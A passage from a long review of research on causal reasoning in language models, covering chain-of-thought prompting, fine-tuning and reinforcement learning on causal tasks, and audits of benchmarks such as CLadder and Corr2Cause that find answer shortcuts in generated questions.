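| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
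| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped several small or older models a lot and the strongest models very little. Across the 22 models and settings with results in all four conditions, the average gain was about as large with unfamiliar placeholder names (about 0.10) as with ordinary words (about 0.11), which supports assertion (b) for this mild distribution shift.

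Dettki concludes that reasoning survives the switch from ordinary words to placeholders. This is true on average, but some models changed a lot when they answered directly. All six Claude models with results for both wordings were less consistent with placeholders, by between 0.06 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.33 (Claude 3.5 Haiku), while GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were much more consistent. When prompts asked for steps, most of the differences between ordinary words and placeholders were small.

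The GPT-5 results show that built-in reasoning can improve scores as much as chain-of-thought prompting. With ordinary words and no request for steps, raising the reasoning effort from minimal to low took GPT-5 nano from 0.47 to 0.95 and GPT-5 mini from 0.47 to 0.92, both slightly larger gains than those from prompting. The "direct" scores of reasoning models such as o3 may therefore also include the benefit of reasoning.

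Explaining away was common too. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), another paper on this benchmark, found it in 27 of 30 models, 24 of which showed more of it than people did. In Dettki's thesis, every model asked to reason step by step showed some explaining away on the ordinary stories. Asking for steps mostly increased it in models that had shown little, and slightly weakened it in some that had shown a lot.

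### What a good fit means

A high R² means that one network can account for a model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. R² also depends on how widely the answers vary. When GPT-3.5 answered directly about the ordinary stories, the typical error in predicting its answers was 6.8 points, slightly less than the 7.6 for o3-mini. Yet GPT-3.5 had an R² of 0.57 and o3-mini 0.96, because GPT-3.5's answers stayed between 50 and 100 while o3-mini's varied much more.

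Whether people look more or less consistent than models also depends partly on whether the comparison uses a typical person or a group average. People score 0.94 in the thesis, higher than 17 of the 29 models and settings that answered the ordinary stories directly. In the 2025 paper, three of the four models fitted better than people. Averaging probably explains the difference. The thesis lists 240 human judgements, too few for 48 students who each answered at least 11 questions, so it seems to have combined students' answers before fitting the network.

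### Irrelevant text

Another challenge was to ignore unneeded sentences. Some prompts had meaningless filler after each causal statement. Others had a sentence from another story, so a statement about ozone and humidity might be followed by one about interest rates and retirement. Some of these distractions were causal claims themselves.

The next table shows the average distance between a model's answers and the network fitted to them, on the 100-point scale. All results are for stories with ordinary words.

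| Model | Direct, original text | Direct, irrelevant text added | Steps, irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.4 | 12.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.5 | 23.3 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

For the first four models, the extra text raised the error by five or six points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning removed most or all of the increase. With the original text, the same request changed their error by about two points at most, so it seems to have helped them specifically with the distraction. It probably elicited an ability the models already had, since they gave more consistent answers without the extra text and the prompt didn't specify which sentences to ignore.

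Irrelevant text increased the error for 14 of the 19 models with both results, but by only 1.4 points on average across all 19. Asking for step-by-step reasoning then reduced the error for 15 of 20 models, but GPT-3.5's error rose from 8 points to 23.

The R² scores don't reflect much of this. GPT-4o's score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99, when the researchers added irrelevant text. The calculation apparently compares average answers to each kind of question, which would hide inconsistency from one story to the next.

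### Whether more deterministic answers are better

Dettki and colleagues describe most models as following rules more strictly than people do. Their index is the average strength of the two causes minus the background chance of the effect, so a model scores 1 if it treats each cause as always sufficient and assumes there are no others. People score about 0.4, based on the values in the thesis, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.98 when it answers directly.

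When mobility is high and one of the two named causes is absent, the network fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gives the other cause a probability of more than 99%, compared with 77% for the network fitted to people's answers. Gemini's answer is better if the story lists every cause and each always raises mobility, but the human answer is better if mobility sometimes rises for other reasons, as it does in any real society. The prompt doesn't specify which is the case, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between people and models.

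Stronger explaining away has the same ambiguity. If the causes are perfectly reliable, nothing else produces the effect and each cause is present half the time, the correct gap is 50 points. The network fitted to the students' answers implies a gap of only about 19 points, so their actual gap of 10 is too small even by that standard. But a model with a gap of 50 points isn't necessarily reasoning better than one with a gap of 20.

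Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't consistently make answers more deterministic. On the ordinary stories, the fitted values imply that it lowered the index for 17 of 25 models and settings, including GPT-4o (from 0.96 to 0.67) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.98 to 0.88). The index rose most for models that had barely used the causal rules, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (from −0.13 to 0.57). For such models the rise is probably an improvement, because a negative index means the background chance of the effect outweighs the strength of the stated causes. GPT-4o's drop could be a sensible allowance for unnamed causes or just hedging.

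A better test would state and vary the strengths of the causes. A model that reasons well should become less certain when told that a cause works only half the time or that other causes are common.

### How much a three-variable graph can test

The collider is one of the most familiar graphs in the study of causation. Common textbook examples are a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and grass that either rain or a sprinkler can make wet. Replacing the variable names with random strings hides only these stories, and the prompt also specifies that each cause can produce the effect independently. Dettki notes that developers may have trained some models to cope with meaningless variable names.

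All 11 kinds of question use this one graph, so predicting the eleventh from the other ten tests whether a model is consistent, not whether it can handle a new structure. The results are good evidence that many models can apply the rules of a collider under new names, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would recognise when those rules don't apply.

Dettki and colleagues tested only colliders, in which two causes share one effect, and they name this as a key limitation. A model may merely have learned to treat the two outer variables as independent until it knows the middle one, and then to treat one as less likely when the other is present. Reversing the arrows, so that one cause has two effects, would test this. Learning that one effect is present should then make the other more likely, but once the cause is known, neither effect should change the probability of the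 other. A model that had learned only the collider pattern would get both answers wrong, while the human tendency to expect things to occur together would at least give the right direction for the first. The study also has no human answers for the prompts with placeholders or irrelevant text, so nobody knows whether people would cope with these changes better than the models did.

### A comparison with everyday objects

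Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), compared people and models on a task that has correct answers but no textbook causal graph. They wrote 20 new questions about replacing a missing tool. In one, the task is to carry water without a glass. The best option is a swimming cap, and the tempting wrong ones are a plate and a fork. Choosing well requires working out which properties of a glass matter for carrying water, which is a looser kind of causal reasoning than calculating an effect.

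The 100 human participants averaged 85.8%. GPT-4o scored about 73% when it named only the chosen object and 85.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3.5 improved by about nine points with the same prompting but still scored far lower. In some responses, GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap is waterproof but couldn't apply that property to a new purpose, concluding that the cap could only keep water out.

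GPT-4o's gain gives some support to assertion (b), because the questions were new and simple word association would tend to lead to the tempting wrong options. But the prompt gave more help than "think step by step", since it told the model to evaluate each object separately, which draws attention to objects the model might otherwise have dismissed. Gjerde and colleagues also didn't try the prompt on questions about ordinary tool use, so their results can't show whether it helps more with unfamiliar uses than with familiar ones.

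## Further training and tests on unseen causal tasks

The comparisons so far changed only the prompt. In further training, researchers change the model itself by training a finished model on causal problems, then test it on new ones without advice on how to solve them. They know exactly what the extra training contained. If the model can solve kinds of problem that the extra training left out, it doesn't need guidance from the user, and assertion (a) is false for that model. Such a result would also count against the idea that models can solve only the kinds of causal problem found in their training material.

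Success on a test is stronger evidence of generalisation when the test differs more from the training data. Most of these studies test models on new questions generated by the same program as the training questions. The graphs and numbers may be new, but the wording, conventions and any mistakes carry over. A model that has learned only the patterns of one program's questions is much less likely to pass a test that other people built for another purpose.

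### Corr2Cause and the renamed variables

The best-known failure comes from Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Each question lists correlations and independences among named variables and proposes a causal relation. The relation counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph of those variables that fits the listed correlations and independences.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only one graph fits, with arrows from A and B into C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: the chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which B is a common cause of A and C. "A directly causes B" is true only in the first graph, so it is invalid.

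About 85% of the proposals in the test are invalid, so the researchers scored models by F1 on the valid ones, reported here out of 100. GPT-4, as of April 2023, scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. One version of GPT-3 scored 26.4 by answering yes to every question, so the comparison with random guessing makes GPT-4 look better than it is. Prompts with worked reasoning did not change the overall result.

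Jin and colleagues then trained 17 models on about 206,000 of these questions. They tested the trained models on the original wording, on reworded proposals, and on questions with the alphabet reversed, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Trained model | Original test | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
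| LLaMA 7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

The original test was also easier than the first column suggests, because the researchers held out individual questions rather than whole lists of correlations. Each six-variable list is paired with 90 proposals to make 90 questions, and more than 99% of the six-variable questions went into training. Nearly every six-variable list in the test had therefore appeared in training with dozens of other proposals. Only the 54 test questions with two or three variables used graph sizes that were not in the training data.

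RoBERTa-Large, the best of the trained models, did worse on some causal relations than others after the renaming. It stayed above 70 on direct causes, confounders and colliders. On indirect causes it accepted fewer than a third of the valid proposals, although most of the proposals it accepted were valid. It seems to have mostly stopped accepting proposals about longer chains of causes when the letters were unfamiliar.

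This is strong evidence that these models had not learned a general method, but weaker evidence that training cannot teach one. The training data used one naming scheme and one set of phrases, and nothing in the data indicated that the letters were interchangeable.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) cited the collapse as a reason to try prompting reasoning models instead of heavy fine-tuning. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) tested Qwen3-32B without training it on the task. Its F1 was 32.7 when the prompt asked for only a yes or no, and 48.3 when the model first had to write out a graph of the stated correlations and then answer with that graph available. It found 66% of the valid proposals, up from 34%, but 62% of its yes answers were still wrong. Sun and colleagues also note that the fixed series of subquestions in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large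 Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* made results more robust to rewording. On this benchmark, detailed prompts achieved some of what training on 206,000 examples had not.

### Opposite answers about the same events

A natural remedy for the Corr2Cause failures is to train models on reasoning as well as answers. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) compared this with training on answers alone, using pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second is whether the monsoon will cause an increase in both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that copies its answer from the most similar training question will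 be wrong.

Other pairs reverse the answers. For example, typing practice improves typing speed during a city's budget week, and budget week causes neither the practice nor the speed. These pairs stop a model from learning that one form of question always has the answer no. Confounders, chains and colliders each have a separate dataset with 1,000 test questions.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, in three ways. One version learned only the answers, and another learned written reasoning followed by the answer. The third began with the full reasoning, but training gradually stopped rewarding it for reproducing the steps, starting with the earliest words. Wang and colleagues call this internalised, or implicit, causal reasoning.

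| Training | Confounders | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Internalised reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on reasoning helped the models a great deal with confounders and colliders, but training on answers alone barely helped. The test prompts contained only the question and an instruction about the format of the answer, so the trained models did not need the user to suggest a method.

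However, the test questions are less new than the opposite answers suggest. The events, the causal relations among them and the question templates all occur in training, and only the second question about the same events is new. The reasoning is also a stock sentence. For pairs like the monsoon one, it states that no causal path runs from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third closes the backdoor path. If that sentence accompanies both questions in a pair, as the description implies, then a training example about the monsoon also contains the answer to the test question about umbrellas. A model could therefore do well by remembering what it had learned about those three events, which takes more than copying a verdict but doesn't require inference about an unfamiliar graph.

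The word "internalised" also overstates the result, because the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning has moved inside the network. In the researchers' formula, the answer still depends on the full written steps throughout training, and they note that these models, too, write steps before answering at test time. The method changes which words the model is scored on during training.

Wang and colleagues also added an irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with ordinary reasoning training and 9 points with internalised training. They interpret the smaller drop as a sign that the model relies less on surface meaning after internalised training. A simpler explanation is that internalised training drops the earliest words first, starting with the irrelevant passage, so the model may have spent less of its training learning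 to reproduce that passage.

### Rewarding correct answers

Models can also learn from their own attempts, without being given examples of reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes attempts with correct answers more likely. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to output the correct answer directly.

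Each of their questions gives a causal graph of ten binary variables and every probability needed to solve it, then asks for the probability of each value of one variable. The answer must be accurate to within 0.01. The researchers trained separate language models on association, intervention and counterfactual questions, using 8,000 questions for each of these three levels, and tested each one on all three. The test questions used new causal models from the same generator, so testing a language model on the level it was trained on measures transfer to new graphs and probabilities. Testing it on another level also measures transfer to a new type of question.

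They measured complexity by the number of variables that matter to the answer. They sorted the test results by complexity but did not hold out the complex questions from training, so the study can't show whether training on small problems transfers to large ones.

The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When training and test questions came from the same level (association, intervention or counterfactual), reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning for the two larger models on association and intervention. It did worse for the smallest model on every level, and for all three models on counterfactuals. When the levels differed, reinforcement learning did better for the two larger models. Its advantage was mainly on the more complex questions, while supervised fine-tuning tended to do better on simple ones.

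The models trained by reinforcement learning also wrote out their reasoning, while the others didn't, so some of their advantage may come from working through calculations in writing.

The transfer between levels is also less impressive because each question includes the complete causal model, so all three levels require many of the same calculations. Suppose ten binary variables form a chain and the question gives the value of the first. A brute-force calculation for the last variable adds up 256 products, one for each combination of values of the eight variables in between. Working along the chain one variable at a time needs only eight short sums. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the two larger models towards this step-by-step method, which would help on any level.

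The training also improved causal reasoning in a narrower sense, by reducing mistakes such as ignoring a dependence or treating an intervention as an observation. Another model, o4-mini, counted these mistakes in 80 responses per level, and its judgements about errors matched those of one of the researchers in 25 of 30 cases.

### What a model can do beforehand

Lu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between model sizes to how well the models could reason before the extra training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already occur sometimes. The 3-billion-parameter model at first tried to work through the sums but rarely got them right, and after training it mostly guessed a number instead of calculating.

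The models without further training provide some of the study's best evidence on prompting. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when only prompted to reason than after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers. The graphs were random, so this supports assertion (b). It also suggests that the prompt elicited an ability that answer-only training neither used nor replaced.

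Neither training nor guidance was enough for counterfactuals. The standard method is to draw two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, with the same unobserved background factors in both. In the responses the researchers read, no model tried this before or after training. Adding hints about the method to the prompt made little difference to accuracy. Answers had to be numerically near-exact, which may have hidden partial progress, but these 2024 models seem to have had too little skill for training or hints to build on.

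*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* reports much higher scores from similar training. Chen, Chen and Lu briefly trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on worked solutions, then compared five methods of further training, each using at least 3,500 questions. The questions covered seven kinds of causal effect, five of them counterfactual, in random graphs of ten variables. Before any of this training, the model scored 27% on the CaLM benchmark. Its score rose to 70% after imitating more worked solutions, to 52% and 57% with two methods based on comparing good and bad solutions, and to 92% and 93.5% with two forms of reinforcement learning.

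Results from the same experiment with other models fit the idea that prior ability matters. Two models that began at about 15% reached 51% and 59% with the best method, while three that began at between 21% and 30% reached 86% or more. Five models are too few to separate the effect of prior ability from the effects of size and earlier training.

### A high score on a copied generator

The 93.5% compares with 55% for OpenAI's o3 and 57% for DeepSeek R1, both much larger models. But Chen and colleagues generated their training questions by copying CaLM's method, so the benchmark questions were new but of a familiar type. Their other five causal tests are altered CaLM questions, and the only outside benchmarks are three sets of mathematics problems, on which the average score hardly changed. The study therefore did not include an independently built test of causal transfer.

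Some of the trained model's lead over o3 probably comes from learning CaLM's conventions. In the paper's main example, the probability of a high "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high, with no confounder. The question asks whether, in cases where congestion was low, a high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The sensible answer is no, because the probability would have fallen. The official answer is yes, with a value of 0.3847, because the answer key subtracts the hypothetical probability from the actual one. A CaLM question that Dai and colleagues reproduce has the same reversal. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained model 90%. On questions about average treatment effects, where the convention is less likely to cause confusion, they scored 84% and 99%.

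The altered questions better show how much the models depend on guidance, because the original ones name the effect to calculate, which reveals part of the method. When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, the model trained on worked solutions fell from 70% to 40%, while the two trained by reinforcement learning still averaged 90%. In another test, where every question required backdoor adjustment, the best of the trained models scored 86.5% and DeepSeek R1 scored 41%. Rewording the whole question lowered the two reinforcement-learning models' scores by only about seven points on average, far less than the drop on Corr2Cause.

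These models learned to choose a method without the user naming it, at least within this family of questions. But the prompts always included "Let's think step by step", so the results do not show how the models would do without being asked to reason. A reasoning model would probably write out steps anyway.

### Tests on seven existing benchmarks

Dai and colleagues come closest to testing the general claim. Their program, UniCo, generates questions about graphs of three to ten variables and presents the questions in symbols, as Python programs and as stories. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the American model Olmo 3 on these questions, then tested them on new graphs from the same program and on seven existing benchmarks, six of them by other researchers.

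On new graphs, average accuracy rose from 24% to 51% for Qwen3-4B, from 25% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 24% to 38% for Olmo 3 7B. All 18 question types in this test had appeared in training. The average gain was 23 points, but it was only eight on the outside benchmarks, so about two thirds of the improvement did not carry over to them. The next table gives the scores on those benchmarks before and after training. The scores are F1 for Corr2Cause, Com² and Executable Counterfactuals, and accuracy for the rest.

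| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable Counterfactuals | 59.3 → 76.7 | 60.1 → 80.4 | 59.9 → 72.8 |
| Corr2Cause | 32.3 → 47.7 | 33.0 → 42.5 | 22.4 → 35.4 |
| CaLM | 59.3 → 70.3 | 60.4 → 73.9 | 56.6 → 61.2 |
| BBEH, causal questions | 46.0 → 55.2 | 47.0 → 54.5 | 48.8 → 51.0 |
| CLadder | 71.2 → 79.0 | 74.9 → 81.0 | 74.2 → 77.3 |
| CounterBench | 67.6 → 73.2 | 66.1 → 70.2 | 58.2 → 59.5 |
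| Com² | 72.9 → 74.6 | 75.5 → 78.3 | 77.6 → 76.7 |

All but one of the 21 scores improved, which is good evidence of transfer, but some of the benchmarks are closer to the training data than others. Executable Counterfactuals, which shares three authors with UniCo, consists of questions about computer programs, as does part of the training data. CaLM and CLadder cover many of the same kinds of effect as UniCo. The gains were smallest on Com², which tests everyday causal judgement and has little in common with probability calculations.

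Corr2Cause is the most interesting case because the model must infer facts about the graph from a list of correlations, whereas UniCo's questions supply information about the graph. Some of the training questions did involve the reverse inference, from a graph to whether two variables were independent. The trained Qwen3-4B scored about as well as the much larger Qwen3-32B had when Sun and colleagues made the larger model draw a graph first. Training on related problems can thus achieve roughly what a structured prompt does, although an F1 below 50 is still poor.

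Other causal training data transferred less well. When Dai and colleagues trained the same models on the questions from Chen and colleagues' study, the average outside score rose by 0.5 to 3.7 points. They used ordinary supervised training, so this doesn't test the reinforcement learning behind the 93.5% result. Training on questions derived from CLadder raised scores on CLadder but lowered the average outside score for both Qwen3 models. Its effects on CounterBench were mixed.

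### Variety and shortcuts in the training data

A smaller experiment suggests why UniCo did better. The researchers varied the content of a training set fixed at 5,000 questions. When they trained Qwen3-4B on only symbols, only code or only stories, accuracy rose by 20 points on average for the form used in training and by less than eight for the other two. A mixture of all forms and levels raised accuracy by 24 points on average, more than training on a single form achieved even on that form. Lampinen and colleagues' small agent had also needed varied graphs before its strategy transferred.

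Random graphs can contain an unintended shortcut too. If nothing confounds a treatment and its outcome, then P(outcome | do(treatment)) equals P(outcome | treatment), and a model that ignores the "do" gets the right answer. Dai and colleagues found that 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions in their first batch had a shortcut of this general kind, where a lower-level calculation was enough. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B answered 29% of such questions correctly and 17% of the others. The researchers reduced the share to 38% but found it difficult to remove more for some types of question. Leaving the share at its natural level in training lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

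One of their examples shows the model avoiding this shortcut. A research aircraft may carry an extra sensor, which affects both whether the crew deploys a dust collector and whether the mission returns useful data. The sensor is on board 12.9% of the time. With the collector deployed, the success rate is 72.8% with the sensor and 56.4% without it. With the collector not deployed, the rates are 63.3% and 71.6%. The effect of deploying the collector is therefore:

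(0.871 × 0.564 + 0.129 × 0.728) − (0.871 × 0.716 + 0.129 × 0.633) = −0.120

Before training, Qwen3-8B mixed the usual deployment rates into the calculation and concluded that the collector helped by 0.108. After training, it compared the two interventions correctly and got −0.120. The story gave no instruction to adjust for the sensor.

The gains on outside tests may not all come from learning about causation. The training solutions came from three stronger models, so the smaller models may also have learned to calculate more carefully. The poor results with CLadder-derived questions suggest that extra training does not automatically help. A better control would be to train the smaller models on non-causal problems with solutions from the same three stronger models.

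Dai and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode. Their results show that small models from 2025 can apply causal training to independently built tests without being told which method to use. The results do not establish how much the same training would help a model that already reasons at length before every answer.

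## High scores of reasoning models and audits of the benchmark

Dai and colleagues trained small models on 66,600 causal problems, which raised their scores on CLadder from the low or middle seventies to about 80%. Reasoning models score above 90% without causal training from the researchers who test them or advice from the user. If their scores come from causal inference, assertion (a), that language models do not reason causally without guidance, is false for those models. In an audit from October 2026, Clarke and colleagues argue that the scores more likely come from patterns that CLadder's program leaves in its questions.

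### Scores without instructions

*CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the first high scores in a February 2025 update. On 100 randomly chosen CLadder questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 92.0% right and OpenAI's o1 got 89.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini got 92.2%, apparently on 500 questions. Three graduate students with training in causal reasoning averaged 94.8%. With a sample of only 100, R1's accuracy on the whole benchmark could easily be anywhere from 85% to 96%. It still clearly beat DeepSeek-V3, a standard model built on the same base, which scored 62% when told to answer directly and 76% when told to reason first.

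The same three reasoning models scored much lower on Corr2Cause, between 38% and 61%, compared with 94.5% for people. These are raw accuracies, and if the sample resembled the full test, a model that always answered no would have scored about 85%. High scores on CLadder therefore didn't extend to all formal causal questions, at least in early 2025.

Vamosi and Forkert (2026) objected in *CRAwDAD* that an overall score from 100 questions can mislead, because CLadder's three levels differ so much in difficulty. They tested two smaller open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

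| Model | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8% | 89.8% | 71.5% | 84.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90.7% | 77.3% | 67.9% | 78.0% |

The second model scored 78%, 14 points below the full R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Chance in the selection of the 100 questions is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so model size is the better explanation. Each model's accuracy differed by little more than two points across sensible stories, absurd stories and invented words.

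The prompt in these runs included the six steps of CausalCoT. Vamosi and Forkert also tried the much shorter prompt from *CausalEval* on 500 sensible questions. The results were about the same, except that Qwen3 scored 4.6 points lower on association questions. The six steps seem to have contributed little, as with GPT-4o in 2024.

In the main experiment, the two models criticised each other's answers for up to four rounds. This raised their overall accuracy to 89.4% and 87.5%, and their accuracy on counterfactual questions to about 80%. The models had no outside help, so together they could identify many of the mistakes that each had made alone.

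More recently, Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested OpenAI's models on them with reasoning off and then at a medium setting. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5 from 81.4% to 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 93.5%. GPT-4o scored 71% in this study but 82% when Shrestha and colleagues let it reason first, so the scores with reasoning off are probably lower because the models answered directly.

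With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on every set of questions, both new and published, including those with absurd stories and invented words. The high scores therefore don't depend on remembering particular questions or on familiar subjects, but they could still depend on patterns common to all the questions the program generates.

### A shortcut in a treatment-effect question

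Suppose a CLadder question used the patient example and listed the recovery rates in this order: 80% for untreated mild cases, 90% for treated mild cases, 40% for untreated severe cases and 50% for treated severe cases. The question is whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. As before, half of the patients have severe cases and the adjusted rates are 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without it, so the answer is yes.

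Comparing only the first two numbers also gives "yes", because the second is larger and the question contains the word "increase". If the word were "decrease", the same comparison would give "no", which would again be correct.

This shortcut leaves out the severe patients, so it fails if the treatment harms enough of them. If only 20% of treated severe cases recovered, the adjusted recovery rate with treatment would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. That is below 0.60, so the correct answer would be no, but the shortcut would still give yes.

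CLadder rarely generates such cases. Clarke and colleagues found that the first two probabilities and the direction of the question are enough to correctly answer nearly all of its treatment-effect questions, including some that list seven probabilities. Questions about the effect on people who received the treatment follow a very similar pattern.

A model can make this comparison without having seen CLadder. When nothing confounds the treatment, comparing two rates is the correct method. Clarke and colleagues also tested four open models that had probably seen little or none of CLadder. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, scored close to chance overall but got 88% of the treatment-effect questions right, and Olmo 3.1 32B got 97%. These questions are too easy to show whether a model is doing causal inference or just comparing two numbers, whatever it was trained on.

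### Patterns that simple programs can learn

To test how many questions could be answered from surface patterns alone, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They did not give it the causal graph. Its inputs were features such as question length, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether the text contained phrases like "increase", "overall" or "does it mean". It answered 87% of the questions correctly.

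Some of the patterns come from answers fixed in the program that generates the questions. In one CLadder question, talent and hard work both affect admission to elite institutions, and their correlation among the people admitted is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects hard work. The correct answer is no, because the correlation comes from selecting on admission, which is a collider. But the program sets the answer from the wording alone. The answer is always no if the question is whether one variable affects the other, and yes if the question is whether it does not. The random forest got every question of this type right.

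In the "easy" version of CLadder, a model can also often predict the answer from the story alone, because the effects in each ordinary story run in a consistent direction. A "hard" version reverses those directions, so a model that had memorised them would do badly on it. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.5% on the hard version and 94.2% on the easy one.

Language models can learn the patterns too. The four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training. After training on 2,000 published questions, all four scored above 80% on the new ones, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final yes-or-no answer. Models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate, which the researchers take as a sign that they were learning something superficial.

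An earlier study had found CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts of this kind. The new results are strong evidence against that, because they show that a model can score above 90% on CLadder without causal reasoning. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons causally.

They do not show how GPT-5.5 achieved its score. The model was likely exposed to CLadder, because the benchmark has been public since 2023, more than 20 other evaluations have used it, and copies have spread widely. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2025 report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm the exposure or measure its effect.

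### Where the two explanations disagree

The researchers say the high scores are most likely due to shortcuts learned from CLadder data. Their results by question type offer a test of this, because the patterns are much stronger for some types than for others. Each pair of scores in the table gives the results with reasoning off, then on.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
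|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 93.8% | 74.9 → 99.1% | 82.8 → 98.9% | 90.2 → 98.8% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 94.2 → 99.6% | 96.2 → 99.6% | 97.4 → 99.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 82.4 → 88.6% | 81.6 → 88.6% | 84.1 → 88.3% |
| What would have happened | 48.6% | 62.2 → 88.9% | 70.1 → 94.0% | 72.2 → 93.4% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 50.7 → 58.6% | 56.9 → 94.5% | 73.1 → 69.7% |

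If the language models relied on the same patterns as the random forest, they should do best on the questions the forest does best on. On collider questions, where the wording alone determines the answer, GPT-5.2 got only 59% right even with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70%. On questions about what would have happened in a particular case, the forest did no better than guessing, but all three models scored about 90% or more with reasoning.

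This is good evidence that the models were doing something other than what the forest does. It doesn't rule out all shortcuts, because a language model can pick up patterns that the forest's few features don't capture.

The gain from reasoning is also hard to explain by shortcuts. The open models trained on CLadder learned its patterns well enough to score above 94% with direct answers. If OpenAI's models had learned the same patterns, they shouldn't have needed reasoning to use them, but they scored only 76% to 84% with reasoning off. A simpler explanation is that models get more of the arithmetic right when they can work through it step by step, although OpenAI may have trained its models to reason on CLadder-like problems, so that they use the patterns only when they write out their steps.

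Results for the Olmo models fit the simpler explanation. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which Clarke and colleagues chose partly because exposure to CLadder was unlikely, scored 55% and 64% on it in their test. Dai and colleagues got 74% and 78% from the same models, apparently because the models could write out their reasoning. The two studies used different CLadder questions, but the two sets were equally difficult for GPT-5.5. Models that are unlikely to have been exposed to the benchmark therefore seem to gain 14 to 19 percentage points from reasoning before they answer.

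### Questions with parts missing

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal calculation needs. A CLadder question opens by stating that no unmentioned factors play a role, then describes the causal graph. Removing either part, or both, lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the graph, the questions no longer have a unique answer in strict logic, so the researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

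But a person with good causal judgement would also lose little without the graph. The patient question would still include the recovery rates by severity and the share of severe cases. Anyone who knows how medicine works would assume that severity came before treatment, adjust for it and get the right answer. The numbers are also a clue, because the program tends to supply the ones that the correct formula uses.

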